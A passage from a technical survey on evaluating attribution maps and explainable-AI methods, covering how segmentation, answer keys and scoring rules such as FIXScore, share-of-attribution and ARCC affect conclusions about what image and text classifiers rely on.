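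Text boxes scored best on insertion and deletion, but the most repeatable explanations came from 16 rectangles that ignore the content of the page. When a fine grid was added to the text boxes, the explanations were less repeatable than those from SLIC. Much of the difference in repeatability therefore comes from the number of regions, because LIME needs more altered copies of the page when it has more coefficients to estimate.

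The experiment by Knab and colleagues supports this reading. Every segmentation method in it produced a similar number of regions, and the standard deviation of a region's score over 16 repeated runs was also similar, at 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 to 0.012 with the conventional algorithms. Segment Anything's advantage in their deletion test was much larger, so the repeatability of the scores doesn't show how good the regions are as units.

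The documents also contained a known shortcut: identification codes printed on the pages. Earlier research had found that networks trained on this collection often rely on these codes and lose accuracy when they are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and with text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. A code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding background. Because they selected the 15 documents by the text-box result, the comparison leaves out any codes that only SLIC would have found. Even so, a person looking for shortcuts with SLIC would have missed most of these 15 codes.

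Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on three ImageNet networks. For each combination, they averaged the class score while hiding the least important pixels first, then subtracted the average while hiding the most important first. With at least 4,000 randomly altered copies per image, LIME, SHAP and two other formulas all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. With only 50 copies, LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8%, and the other two to 16.0%.

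Pihlgren and Främling found that the formula hardly mattered given enough copies. Segmentation had a larger effect, as did smoothing, which gives each pixel a weighted average of nearby regions' scores. When papers compare complete methods, each with its own segmentation, an advantage attributed to the formula may therefore come from the regions.

Random variation complicates such comparisons. *SAM*, a 2020 paper unrelated to the segmentation model of that name, found that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of copies, so comparing a single pair of maps is not enough to separate this variation from the effect of the segmentation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets people correct the regions by hand and reports that automatic segmentation does worse than expert-assisted segmentation when features are noisy or partly covered.

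### Comparing regions with expert units

Specialists can supply the regions from the start. Psychologists who assess drawings of people look at individual body parts, so *PCEvE* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) detects parts such as hair, eyes and hands and computes a Shapley value for each. With seven parts, this requires 128 versions of the drawing. The scores show which parts affect the prediction, but psychologists also consider proportions and missing parts. A high score for "hand" doesn't show whether the hand's size or shape mattered, and a hand the child never drew has no pixels to remove.

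Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measure how well automatic grouping recovers expert units. FIX stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts". For an input x with d variables and a set of groups Ĝ, the score is

FIXScore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) · Σ_i a_i

a_i = (1/|Ĝ_i|) · Σ_{g ∈ Ĝ_i} ExpertAlign(g, x)

Here Ĝ_i contains the groups that include variable i, and a_i is 0 if there are none. ExpertAlign is a value from 0 to 1 for each group. For the two medical datasets, this value is the group's overlap with the best-matching anatomical structure. For the others, Jin and colleagues worked with specialists to write a formula for a good group. Suppose an organ covers 40 of an image's 100 pixels and a method returns one group of 50 pixels that contains the organ. The overlap is 40/50, or 0.8, but the other 50 pixels belong to no group and get 0, so the score is 0.4.

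The table compares the best grouping method on each dataset with a baseline that puts the whole input into one group:

| Data | Expert unit | Whole input as one group | Best grouping method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | Liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle | 0.46 | Segment Anything, 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | 14 structures, such as the heart and lungs | 0.22 | Quick Shift, 0.34 |
| Maps of matter in the universe | Areas of only low or only very high density | 0.55 | Watershed, 0.56 |
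| Changing brightness of stars and galaxies | Periods of steady change at one wavelength | 0.02 | Clustering, 0.26 |
| Politeness in Wikipedia discussions | Words of one kind, such as apologies | 0.61 | Single words, 0.69 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | Words for closely related emotions | 0.01 | Single words, 0.12 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each dataset has its own ExpertAlign function. No method scored best on every dataset. Segment Anything scored 0.32 on the X-rays, close to Quick Shift. Square patches scored only 0.03 on the surgical images and 0.10 on the X-rays.

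On the surgical images, no grouping method beat the baseline that does no grouping. The scoring formula partly explains this. A group that covers the whole image gets a score equal to the fraction of the image occupied by the largest annotated structure, which averages 46%. Even a method that reproduced the surgeons' annotations exactly would score only the fraction of the image that the annotations cover in total. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.55, so that task hardly distinguishes between methods.

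The successor, Havaldar, You and colleagues' *T-FIX* (2025), applies the idea to explanations that language models write in words. It keeps five of the six tasks, drops the chest X-rays, and adds the prediction of cardiac arrest and sepsis. Specialists approve a list of criteria for each task, such as the fact that sepsis progresses faster in people over 65. An evaluating language model then does the following:

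1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input does not support or that do not explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group 1 (complete match), 0.5 (partial match) or 0 (no match).
4. It gives each claim the best rating among its groups, and averages over all claims, with 0 for rejected ones.

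An explanation with two complete matches, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one invented claim would score 2.5/5, or 0.5. Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models available in January 2026. With plain prompts, average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, and from 0.32 to 0.76 in medicine. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently raise scores. Scores had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of the answers.

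A language model drafted the criteria, and the specialists left about 90% of them unchanged, so some may reflect the model's drafts more than what the specialists would have listed unprompted. Both benchmarks also measure only agreement with the expert standard, and a language model could write the reasons a doctor would give even if it reached its answer another way.

### Sum-of-Parts and the limits of single-variable scores

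*Sum-of-Parts* builds the groups into the model. It concerns networks whose output is a weighted sum of contributions from separate groups of variables:

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h(x_{G_i})

Here, h makes a prediction from group G_i alone, and θ_i(x) is the weight of that prediction. The group's contribution is α_i = θ_i(x) · h(x_{G_i}), so the explanation is part of the calculation. If every group contains a single variable, the model cannot represent some functions exactly.

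The theorem assumes d binary variables in three sets of equal size, S_1, S_2 and S_3, and the target function

p(x) = Π_{i ∈ S_1 ∪ S_2} x_i + Π_{j ∈ S_2 ∪ S_3} x_j

The paper calls these variables correlated, but the assumption is that they act together through multiplication, not that they tend to occur together in the data. At the input where every variable is 1, each variable has a fixed contribution α_i. For a subset S of the variables, the insertion error is the gap between the true effect of adding S to an empty input and the sum of its contributions:

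| p(x_S) − p(0) − Σ_{i ∈ S} α_i |

The theorem gives a lower bound, computable by linear programming, on the total of these errors over all 2^d subsets. A companion theorem does the same for deletion when the target is the product of all the variables. The two-variable case shows where the error comes from. If the output is x_1 · x_2 and both variables are 1, removing either or both lowers the output by 1. Scores with no error would need α_1 = 1, α_2 = 1 and α_1 + α_2 = 1, which is impossible. The three errors add up to at least 1 whatever the scores are.

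The theorems do not establish how fast the minimum error grows with d. The researchers calculated bounds for 2 to 20 variables, fitted curves to them, and conjectured that the growth is exponential. In the fitted curves, each extra variable eventually multiplies the total by about 1.9 for deletion and 1.2 for insertion.

However, the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so the average error per subset eventually falls. With 18 variables, giving every variable a score of 0 gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, because p is 0 for nearly all of them. Yet those scores are useless for the intact input, where they add up to 0 but the output is 2. The theorem proves that single-variable scores cannot be right for every subset, but it doesn't prove that their typical error is large.

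Groups remove the error for these functions. With the two groups S_1 ∪ S_2 and S_2 ∪ S_3, each contributing 1 when complete, there is no error for any insertion or deletion. In general, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. The two groups here share S_2, so an ordinary segmentation like LIME's, whose segments do not overlap, could not provide them.

The terms of a real image classifier are unknown, so Sum-of-Parts learns its groups during training. An attention module scores the image patches several times, each time selecting the top 20% as one group. A frozen, pretrained network makes a prediction from each group, with the other patches masked. A second attention module then weights the predictions, giving many a weight of zero, and adds them up. Training changes only the two attention modules and uses only the correct answers, not examples of good groups.

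| Task | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (error rate) | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Maps of matter in the universe (mean squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Questions about a text (error rate) | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The alternatives to Sum-of-Parts are other models with built-in attributions and ordinary attribution methods converted into such models. The converted methods had to predict from a single group containing 20% of the input, while Sum-of-Parts could combine up to 20 groups, so part of its lead may come from using more of the image. Its error on photographs was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and using more than five reduced it little further.

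The learned groups also matched annotated objects better than the alternatives, with an overlap of 0.63 compared with 0.51 for the next best. On the maps of matter, empty areas had more weight than dense clusters (51% compared with 34% for one of the two quantities the model estimates). A separate network could not predict the class of a photograph from the shapes of the groups alone, so the shapes did not encode the class.

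These explanations are exact for the new model but not for the original network. The new model makes almost three times as many errors on photographs as the original. The explanations also don't show how the frozen network reaches a prediction from a group, or why the second module gives that group its weight.

The theorem has limited bearing on explanations computed after training. These explanations don't replace the network, so they don't reduce its accuracy. The same impossibility applies if sums of pixel scores are expected to predict the effect of every possible deletion. But the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients guarantee only that all the scores add up to the total change, and for x_1 · x_2 they do this by giving each variable 0.5. The theorem also doesn't show that superpixels are better than pixels in general, since groups remove the error only if they match the way the model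 combines its inputs.

### Readable regions and true explanations

Critics object that regions people recognise can make an explanation convincing without making it an accurate account of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls convincing explanations plausible and accurate ones faithful, and warns that confusing the two is dangerous. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that measures of plausibility give low scores to correct explanations of a model that reasons unlike a person. In the document experiment, a map that marks only the identification code would match poorly with an archivist's idea of what makes a page an invoice, even if the network used only that code. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision,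 not to be persuaded that it is right.

The counterargument is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats intelligibility as a condition of usefulness and notes that a faithful explanation can be unintelligible. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users could not understand algorithmically correct technical explanations and asked for concrete examples related to their work in care. An AI expert in the same study warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists plausibility as a desirable property because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. The second reason is weaker, because plausibility makes false explanations easier to accept too.

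The objection is strongest against using plausibility as evidence that an explanation is correct, while the reply best supports using it to choose regions. Text boxes, which are easy to read, exposed a shortcut that SLIC concealed. But the outline of the square is just as easy to read, and it hides the fact that the model uses only the edge. Readability therefore cannot settle whether a region meets the model standard, though further removals can provide evidence.

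If the edge model's square is divided into its frame and interior, removing the frame lowers the output by 1 and removing the interior changes nothing, so the original region was too large. For a network that needs only some red pixels, either part would be enough, so the output would change much only if both were removed. A low individual score would then be no reason to discard either part.

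## How can a test establish which factor a model uses, and how do maps score?

To test an attribution map, researchers need to know from some other source what the network relies on. Planting a factor that predicts the label isn't enough, because a network can ignore it. Two of the three types of network trained by Scimeca and colleagues ignored shape, for example. Researchers who assumed that these networks used shape would have rejected correct maps.

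Researchers also need an answer key to compare the map with. The key can specify a place, such as the pixels of an object, or a property, such as the object's colour. It is usually a mask, an image that marks which pixels are relevant.

### Making a network depend on a known factor

One approach is to compare two networks trained on different tasks. To build the BAM dataset, Yang and Kim (2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*) cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither predicts the other. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from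 94.0% to 95.5%. This shows that the objects matter more to the object network, but not how much they matter to either network.

BAM also includes networks for which an object does help predict the scene. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into every image of some scene classes, from one class up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%.

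In the first of these cases, a dog always meant a bamboo forest, but the network could usually recognize the forest without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network could even rely on the scene alone, because the scene also predicts the label perfectly. They tested this on a similar dataset of dogs and birds by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background predicted the animal. A trained network reached high accuracy on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone, and on both together, so we can't assume that a correct map would mark only the background.

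The drop of 19 percentage points in BAM is some evidence that the network used the dog. But the network had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar image. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between the object network and the scene network, which supports a weaker claim.

Zhou and colleagues remove the alternative by making the original image useless for predicting the label:

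1. They take photographs of two bird species that networks easily confuse, and give each photograph one of two labels at random.
2. They add an artefact to every photograph with the positive label and leave the others unchanged.
3. They train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy on other photographs that they have treated in the same way.

After step 1, nothing about the bird predicts the label, so a network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of 50%. The probability of guessing at least 190 of 200 test photographs correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the artefact.

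The team used five artefacts that could enter a real dataset by accident: blur around the edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted hue, a stripe with random pixel noise, and a watermark. The watermark is "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random within a fixed rectangle. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each with a randomly chosen artefact and pair of species, and scored attribution maps for the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

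Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that controlling the data isn't enough to establish what a trained network uses. They trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects near the edge.

With random labels, an accurate network must use something inside the altered area, but it need not use all of it. For example, a few pixels of a stripe may be enough to detect a change in its hue. A fair test can therefore penalise attribution outside the area, but not gaps in attribution within it.

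Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common of several target colours in an image. It recognises a target colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B by computing

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

where each I is 1 if the pixel's value in that channel is exactly right and 0 otherwise. A pixel that matches in all three channels gives 3 − 2 = 1, and any other pixel gives 0. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and the colour with the highest count wins.

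Every pixel of a target colour matters equally to this network. The designers know that these pixels matter because of their colour, and they know whether each one counts for or against a class. For the class "orange", orange pixels count in favour and pixels of the other target colours count against, just as evidence for "dog" counts against "cat".

The disadvantage is that this network was not trained. With 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, it is about the size of a small ordinary network, but trained networks may distribute their calculations much less neatly. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat passing on it as a minimum requirement. A method that fails cannot be reliable for every network of this kind, but one that passes may still fail on other networks.

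### How much attribution falls inside the right area

Zhou and colleagues score a map by the share of its attribution that falls inside the altered area F:

share(F) = Σ_{i ∈ F} |e_i| / Σ_i |e_i|

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole image. Since only the altered area predicts the label, the share should be close to 100% whatever the area's size. A random map gets a share equal to the area's fraction of the image, so a raw share is hard to interpret without knowing how large the area is.

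None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. Per pixel, the altered area received about 3.3 times as much attribution as the rest, so a viewer might well notice it, but almost a third of the attribution lay on pixels that could not have produced the network's accuracy.

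Faint noise outside the altered area can lower the share a lot. If the area is 10% of the image and every pixel outside it has one ninth of the attribution of a pixel inside, the share is only 50%, although the area would stand out clearly on the map. A low share therefore doesn't prove that people would overlook the artefact.

The results also depended on the artefact. As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so the share should rise. It rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. For the other artefacts, including the hue shift, the rise was slight or erratic. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the artefacts were, for example by shifting the hue by between 5% and 25% of its range. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently with visibility. This is a practical problem because people most need maps for artefacts they can't easily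 see.

In another experiment, the labels were only partly random. Each photograph kept its original label with probability r, so for r above 0.5, the bird regained some predictive value. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value to work out how much credit the artefact should still receive. They treated the artefact M and the rest of the image O as two players, with the classifier's accuracy a as the payoff:

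v(M) = ½ · [ a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O) ]

For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M, O) are both 1. With no information, a(∅) is 0.5, and with the bird alone, a(O) is at most r. So v(M) is at least ½ · (1.5 − r). Since the total to be divided is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the artefact should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r. If 80% of the photographs keep their labels, this minimum is 70%.

The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as this calculation suggests. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only in images that contained a watermark. For the hue shift and the other three artefacts, even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, didn't show the trend. This mismatch isn't strictly a contradiction, because the formula divides up the classifier's accuracy, measured over many images, while SHAP divides up the classifier's output for a single image.

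### When the evidence is something missing

In the watermark experiment, half of the photographs have no watermark. The network can classify these only by checking the rectangle where a watermark could appear and finding none. The empty rectangle is therefore evidence for the negative label, and a correct map should mark it.

The same reasoning affects how researchers draw the answer key. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could classify an image as negative because the top is empty. If the key contained only the watermark at the bottom, a map that correctly highlighted the top would be marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all areas that any artefact could alter as the key for every image.

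The maps were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class by default unless it detects a watermark. Absence is also harder to detect with removal methods. Covering a watermark removes the evidence for the positive class, but covering an empty corner still leaves it without a watermark, so the output may not change. A method would have to add a watermark to show that its absence mattered.

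Absence also complicates a more recent test. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, placed on crowded illustrations from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background cannot predict the class, and they reason that only the pixels of the shape matter. But the interior of an empty square shows the background. A mask that marked only the outline would count attribution in the interior as an error, even though the network may need to look there to distinguish an empty square from a filled one.

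### Scores in other controlled tests

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) measures the share of attribution that falls inside an answer key, using rendered scenes of three to ten geometric objects. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For simple questions, the key contains the pixels of the one object the question is about. Changing the question changes the key but not the image, so a map that outlines every object cannot score well.

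On simple questions that the model answered correctly, layer-wise relevance propagation placed an average of 85% of its attribution on the right object. Integrated Gradients placed 71% there, SmoothGrad 60% and guided backpropagation 58%. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods.

These figures are optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored best against the answer key. Integrated Gradients, for example, reached 71% with a baseline of the average colour, but only 27% with a black baseline. Someone explaining a network without an answer key would not know which baseline to choose.

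The key also assumes that the network uses only the object that determines the correct answer, but the network might also use other objects, for instance to rule them out. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object in question. The shares hardly changed, rising by no more than 0.02 for the three best methods. The researchers concluded that the network concentrates on the right object for all types of question. Their argument is partly circular, because it uses the attribution maps under test as evidence of what the network does.

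The colour-counting network by Zhang and colleagues needs no such assumption. Their score combines the share of attribution inside the key with how fully the map covers the key, and a method passes if it scores at least 0.5. Requiring coverage is fair here because the network uses every pixel in the key.

Integrated Gradients and a method that covers patches of the image both failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in every channel. LIME's result depended on the segmentation: it passed with regions from Segment Anything, passed more narrowly with Quick Shift, and failed with Felzenszwalb's algorithm. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed only when the team ignored the signs of the attributions, which distinguish evidence for a colour from evidence against it. It found the relevant pixels but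 often gave them the wrong sign, and the signs could differ even between neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network then classified the reviews with over 97% accuracy. It combined the words using attention weights, which people often read as attributions. The articles were the only useful evidence, but they received just 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Across eleven training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

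These weights apply to internal representations that already mix information from neighbouring words. A plausible explanation for the result is that information about an article reaches the classifier through the words around it. The classifier would then really be attending to those words, but the weights would mislead a reader who wants to know which words in the review mattered.

Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. With one exception, they selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, and these models also selected some irrelevant articles from the other half.

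### Whether maps rank the parts correctly

A map can mark all the relevant parts of an object and still rank their importance wrongly. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset to test this ranking. It contains rendered birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. These parts come in several shapes and colours. The researchers can remove any part and render the bird again, so that the real background appears in its place instead of a black patch.

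The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not unlike the images the network was trained on. The ground-truth importance g_j of a part is the drop in the class score when the renderer omits only that part (leave-one-out removal).

Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by g_j. They rescale the correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. Converted back to the usual scale, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the results for four methods on three networks were:

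| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RISE estimates a pixel's importance from the network's outputs for many randomly masked copies of the image. Its correlation of 0.58 on the vision transformer was the highest of the study's 24 combinations of network and method. It reached only 0.12 on the ResNet-50, so a method's good result on one network is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

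The methods were much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of whether a map marks the parts the network needs and leaves out those it doesn't. These results support using maps to list candidate parts, but not to decide, for example, that the beak matters more than the tail.

However, the ranking by g_j isn't the only defensible one. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species in the dataset, so fewer than five parts are often enough to identify a bird. If the beak and the tail are each sufficient, both may get a low g_j, like the 100 redundant pixels, and the Shapley value would score lower for giving them credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their key assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

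In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which removed colour as a possible factor. Some species had differed only in colour and became identical, so the number of classes fell from 50 to 47. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the centre, so removing a wing changes the corresponding stretch of the series. For tables, they trained a network on three variables with evenly spaced values and measured how the output changed when one variable dropped by one step.

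They compared nine methods with the measured effects. The table gives the average similarity between each method's attributions and the key, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means that the team did not test the combination:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
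| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples, and T-SHAP applies Shapley values to stretches of a time series. LORE derives its scores from artificial examples similar to the input.

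The gradient's score of 0.98 on tables is less informative than it seems. The key measures the effect of a step of one hundredth of a variable's range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients measures the change from a baseline of zero, so it could measure that change perfectly and still disagree with the key.

KernelSHAP probably failed on time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate variable. T-SHAP, which grouped neighbouring steps, did much better. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also point out that they gave KernelSHAP a very small set of reference examples to keep the calculation manageable.

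### How the scoring rule changes the result

On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity to the key but the highest score on a measure of whether relevant pixels receive higher attributions than randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.93, KernelSHAP 0.85, and the other four methods between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP used superpixels that separated the bird from the background, so they found the bird well but divided the attribution among its parts incorrectly.

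Scoring rules can also favour maps that contain no information. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on implanted triggers, which are patterns that make a network give an answer its developers chose in advance. It scored each map by its average absolute difference per pixel from a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros. The exception was the method of covering patches that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

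The blank map is hard to beat because small errors across the many pixels outside the trigger add up. Suppose the trigger covers 4,096 of an image's 50,176 pixels. The blank map is wrong by 1 at each trigger pixel, so its total error is 4,096. A map that gives every trigger pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1 has a total error of 4,608, although a viewer would find the trigger at once. A map that is zero except for one bright pixel on the trigger beats the blank map, although a viewer might miss it. The result is strong evidence that the maps don't reproduce the mask, but weak evidence about whether they would help a person find the trigger.

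BAM has three scores that rank attribution methods differently. The model contrast score is the average attribution to the pasted objects in the object network minus the average in the scene network, and a good method should have a large score. Grad-CAM scored highest among the methods that produce maps, while guided backpropagation hardly distinguished between the two networks.

The input dependence rate is how often a pasted object receives less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. It uses only the scene network, which does slightly better without the objects. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted a visible, dog-like patch until it barely affected the network's output, then checked whether adding it changed the attribution of that area by more than 10%. It did in over 80% of images for most methods, except Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Plain gradients did well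 on both rates but poorly on the contrast score.

Grad-CAM's results vary even more across datasets, from near the top in BAM to near the bottom in CLEVR-XAI. Target size may explain part of this. BAM's objects span a third to a half of the scene, while CLEVR-XAI's rendered objects are often small and close together, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid cannot separate them well.

Ordinary photographs have no answer key, so researchers usually rely on insertion and deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues checked these tests with their colour-counting network. When they ranked attribution methods by an insertion test, the ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the one from the answer key. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. For a deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The insertion and deletion results for region-based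 methods such as SWAG and DSEG-LIME may have the same weakness, because those tests also show the network altered images.

Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes for the same purpose. They compared several common scores with the similarity between each map and the mask of the shape. The worst was Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. The team's own score, ARCC, agreed best with the mask:

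ARCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD )

Coherency measures whether the method gives a similar map for the masked image, and complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. ROAD compares the effect of replacing the least important pixels with that of replacing the most important ones. Because ARCC is a harmonic mean of three terms, one low term reduces the score sharply. With coherency at 0.9, complexity at 0.2 and ROAD at 0.1, the ordinary average of the terms would be 0.6, but ARCC is 0.24. On FunnyBirds, ARCC agreed with the answer key about as well as ROAD alone, so its advantage may be limited to some kinds of data.

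### Places and properties

The designers of these tests often know which property the network uses, but their answer keys rarely include it:

| Test | What the designers know | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted on scenes (BAM) | The object matters more to one network than to another | An expected difference in the attribution of the object |
| Random labels with planted artefacts | Only the artefact predicts the label | A place: the area that the artefacts can alter |
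| Reviews with changed articles | Only the choice of article predicts the label | Places: the positions of the articles |
| Colour-counting network (AttributionLab) | Every weight, so also that only colour counts | Places, with the direction of each pixel's effect |
| Questions about rendered scenes (CLEVR-XAI) | Which object determines the correct answer | A place: the pixels of that object |
| Birds with removable parts (FunnyBirds) | The effect of removing each part | Named places, with a number for each |
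| Silhouettes and time series | The effect of removing each part, with colour excluded | Places, with a number for each |
| Tables | The effect of a small change in each variable | Named variables, with a number for each |
| Randomly coloured shapes | The background and the colour do not predict the class | A place: the pixels of the shape |
| Implanted triggers | The developers trained the network to respond to the trigger | A place: the pixels of the trigger |

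The difference matters less for tables and text than for images, because a group of highlighted pixels has no name. A variable called "age" is already a property, and a reader who sees "the" highlighted in every positive review can name the word.

An answer key that is only a mask cannot test whether a map identifies colour. A perfect map marks the pixels of coloured figures both for the colour-counting network, which uses only colour, and for the networks trained on randomly coloured shapes, which gain nothing from colour. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a stripe of shifted hue has the same key as a stripe of random noise in the same position. In CLEVR-XAI, questions about the colour and the size of the same object have the same key. Arras and colleagues merge each pixel's red, green and blue attributions before scoring because they are interested in location, not colour channels.

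FunnyBirds comes closer because its key lists the parts, but removing a wing removes both its colour and its shape. The renderer could separate them by swapping the wing for one of the same shape in another colour. The key would then contain one number for the wing's colour and another for its shape, and a map with one score per pixel could not match both.

BAM's contrast score could be applied more easily to a property such as colour, because it needs only one number for a named concept. This allowed Yang and Kim to include TCAV, a concept explanation that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept without locating it in the image. TCAV distinguished between the two networks better than any of the maps. The concepts tested were objects such as dogs, so the result doesn't establish that TCAV would do as well for a colour.

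## Why can a map mark the right object and still hide that colour matters?

Whether a network recognises an object by its colour or its shape, its evidence comes from the object's pixels. A correct attribution map can therefore look the same for a network that uses colour and for one that ignores it. Two very small models show what such a map leaves out.

### Two models with identical maps

Suppose an object has four pixels, each with a red value r and a blue value b. Model A subtracts the average blue value from the average red value, and model B averages their sum:

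f_A = mean(r) − mean(b)

f_B = mean(r + b)

Model A measures how red the object is compared with how blue it is, while model B measures brightness. A small increase in one pixel's red value raises both outputs by a quarter of that increase. A small increase in its blue value lowers A's output and raises B's, again by a quarter of the increase.

A map with one score per pixel has to combine the red and blue gradients. Adding their absolute values gives ¼ + ¼ = ½ at every pixel for both models. The rule used by Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps the largest absolute value, gives ¼ for both. Either way, the two maps are identical, but the models respond very differently to a change of colour:

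| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at each pixel (red, blue) | (¼, −¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| Score on the map | ½ | ½ |
| Change in output when red rises by d and blue falls by d | 2d | 0 |
| Change in output when red and blue both rise by d | 0 | 2d |

Both maps are correct, because both models depend equally on all four pixels. A viewer can correctly conclude from either map that the model relies on the object, but cannot tell whether it relies on colour, which only model A does.

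Adding the two gradients with their signs would distinguish the models, but the result would be misleading. Model A depends entirely on colour, yet its map would be blank because every pixel would get ¼ − ¼ = 0.

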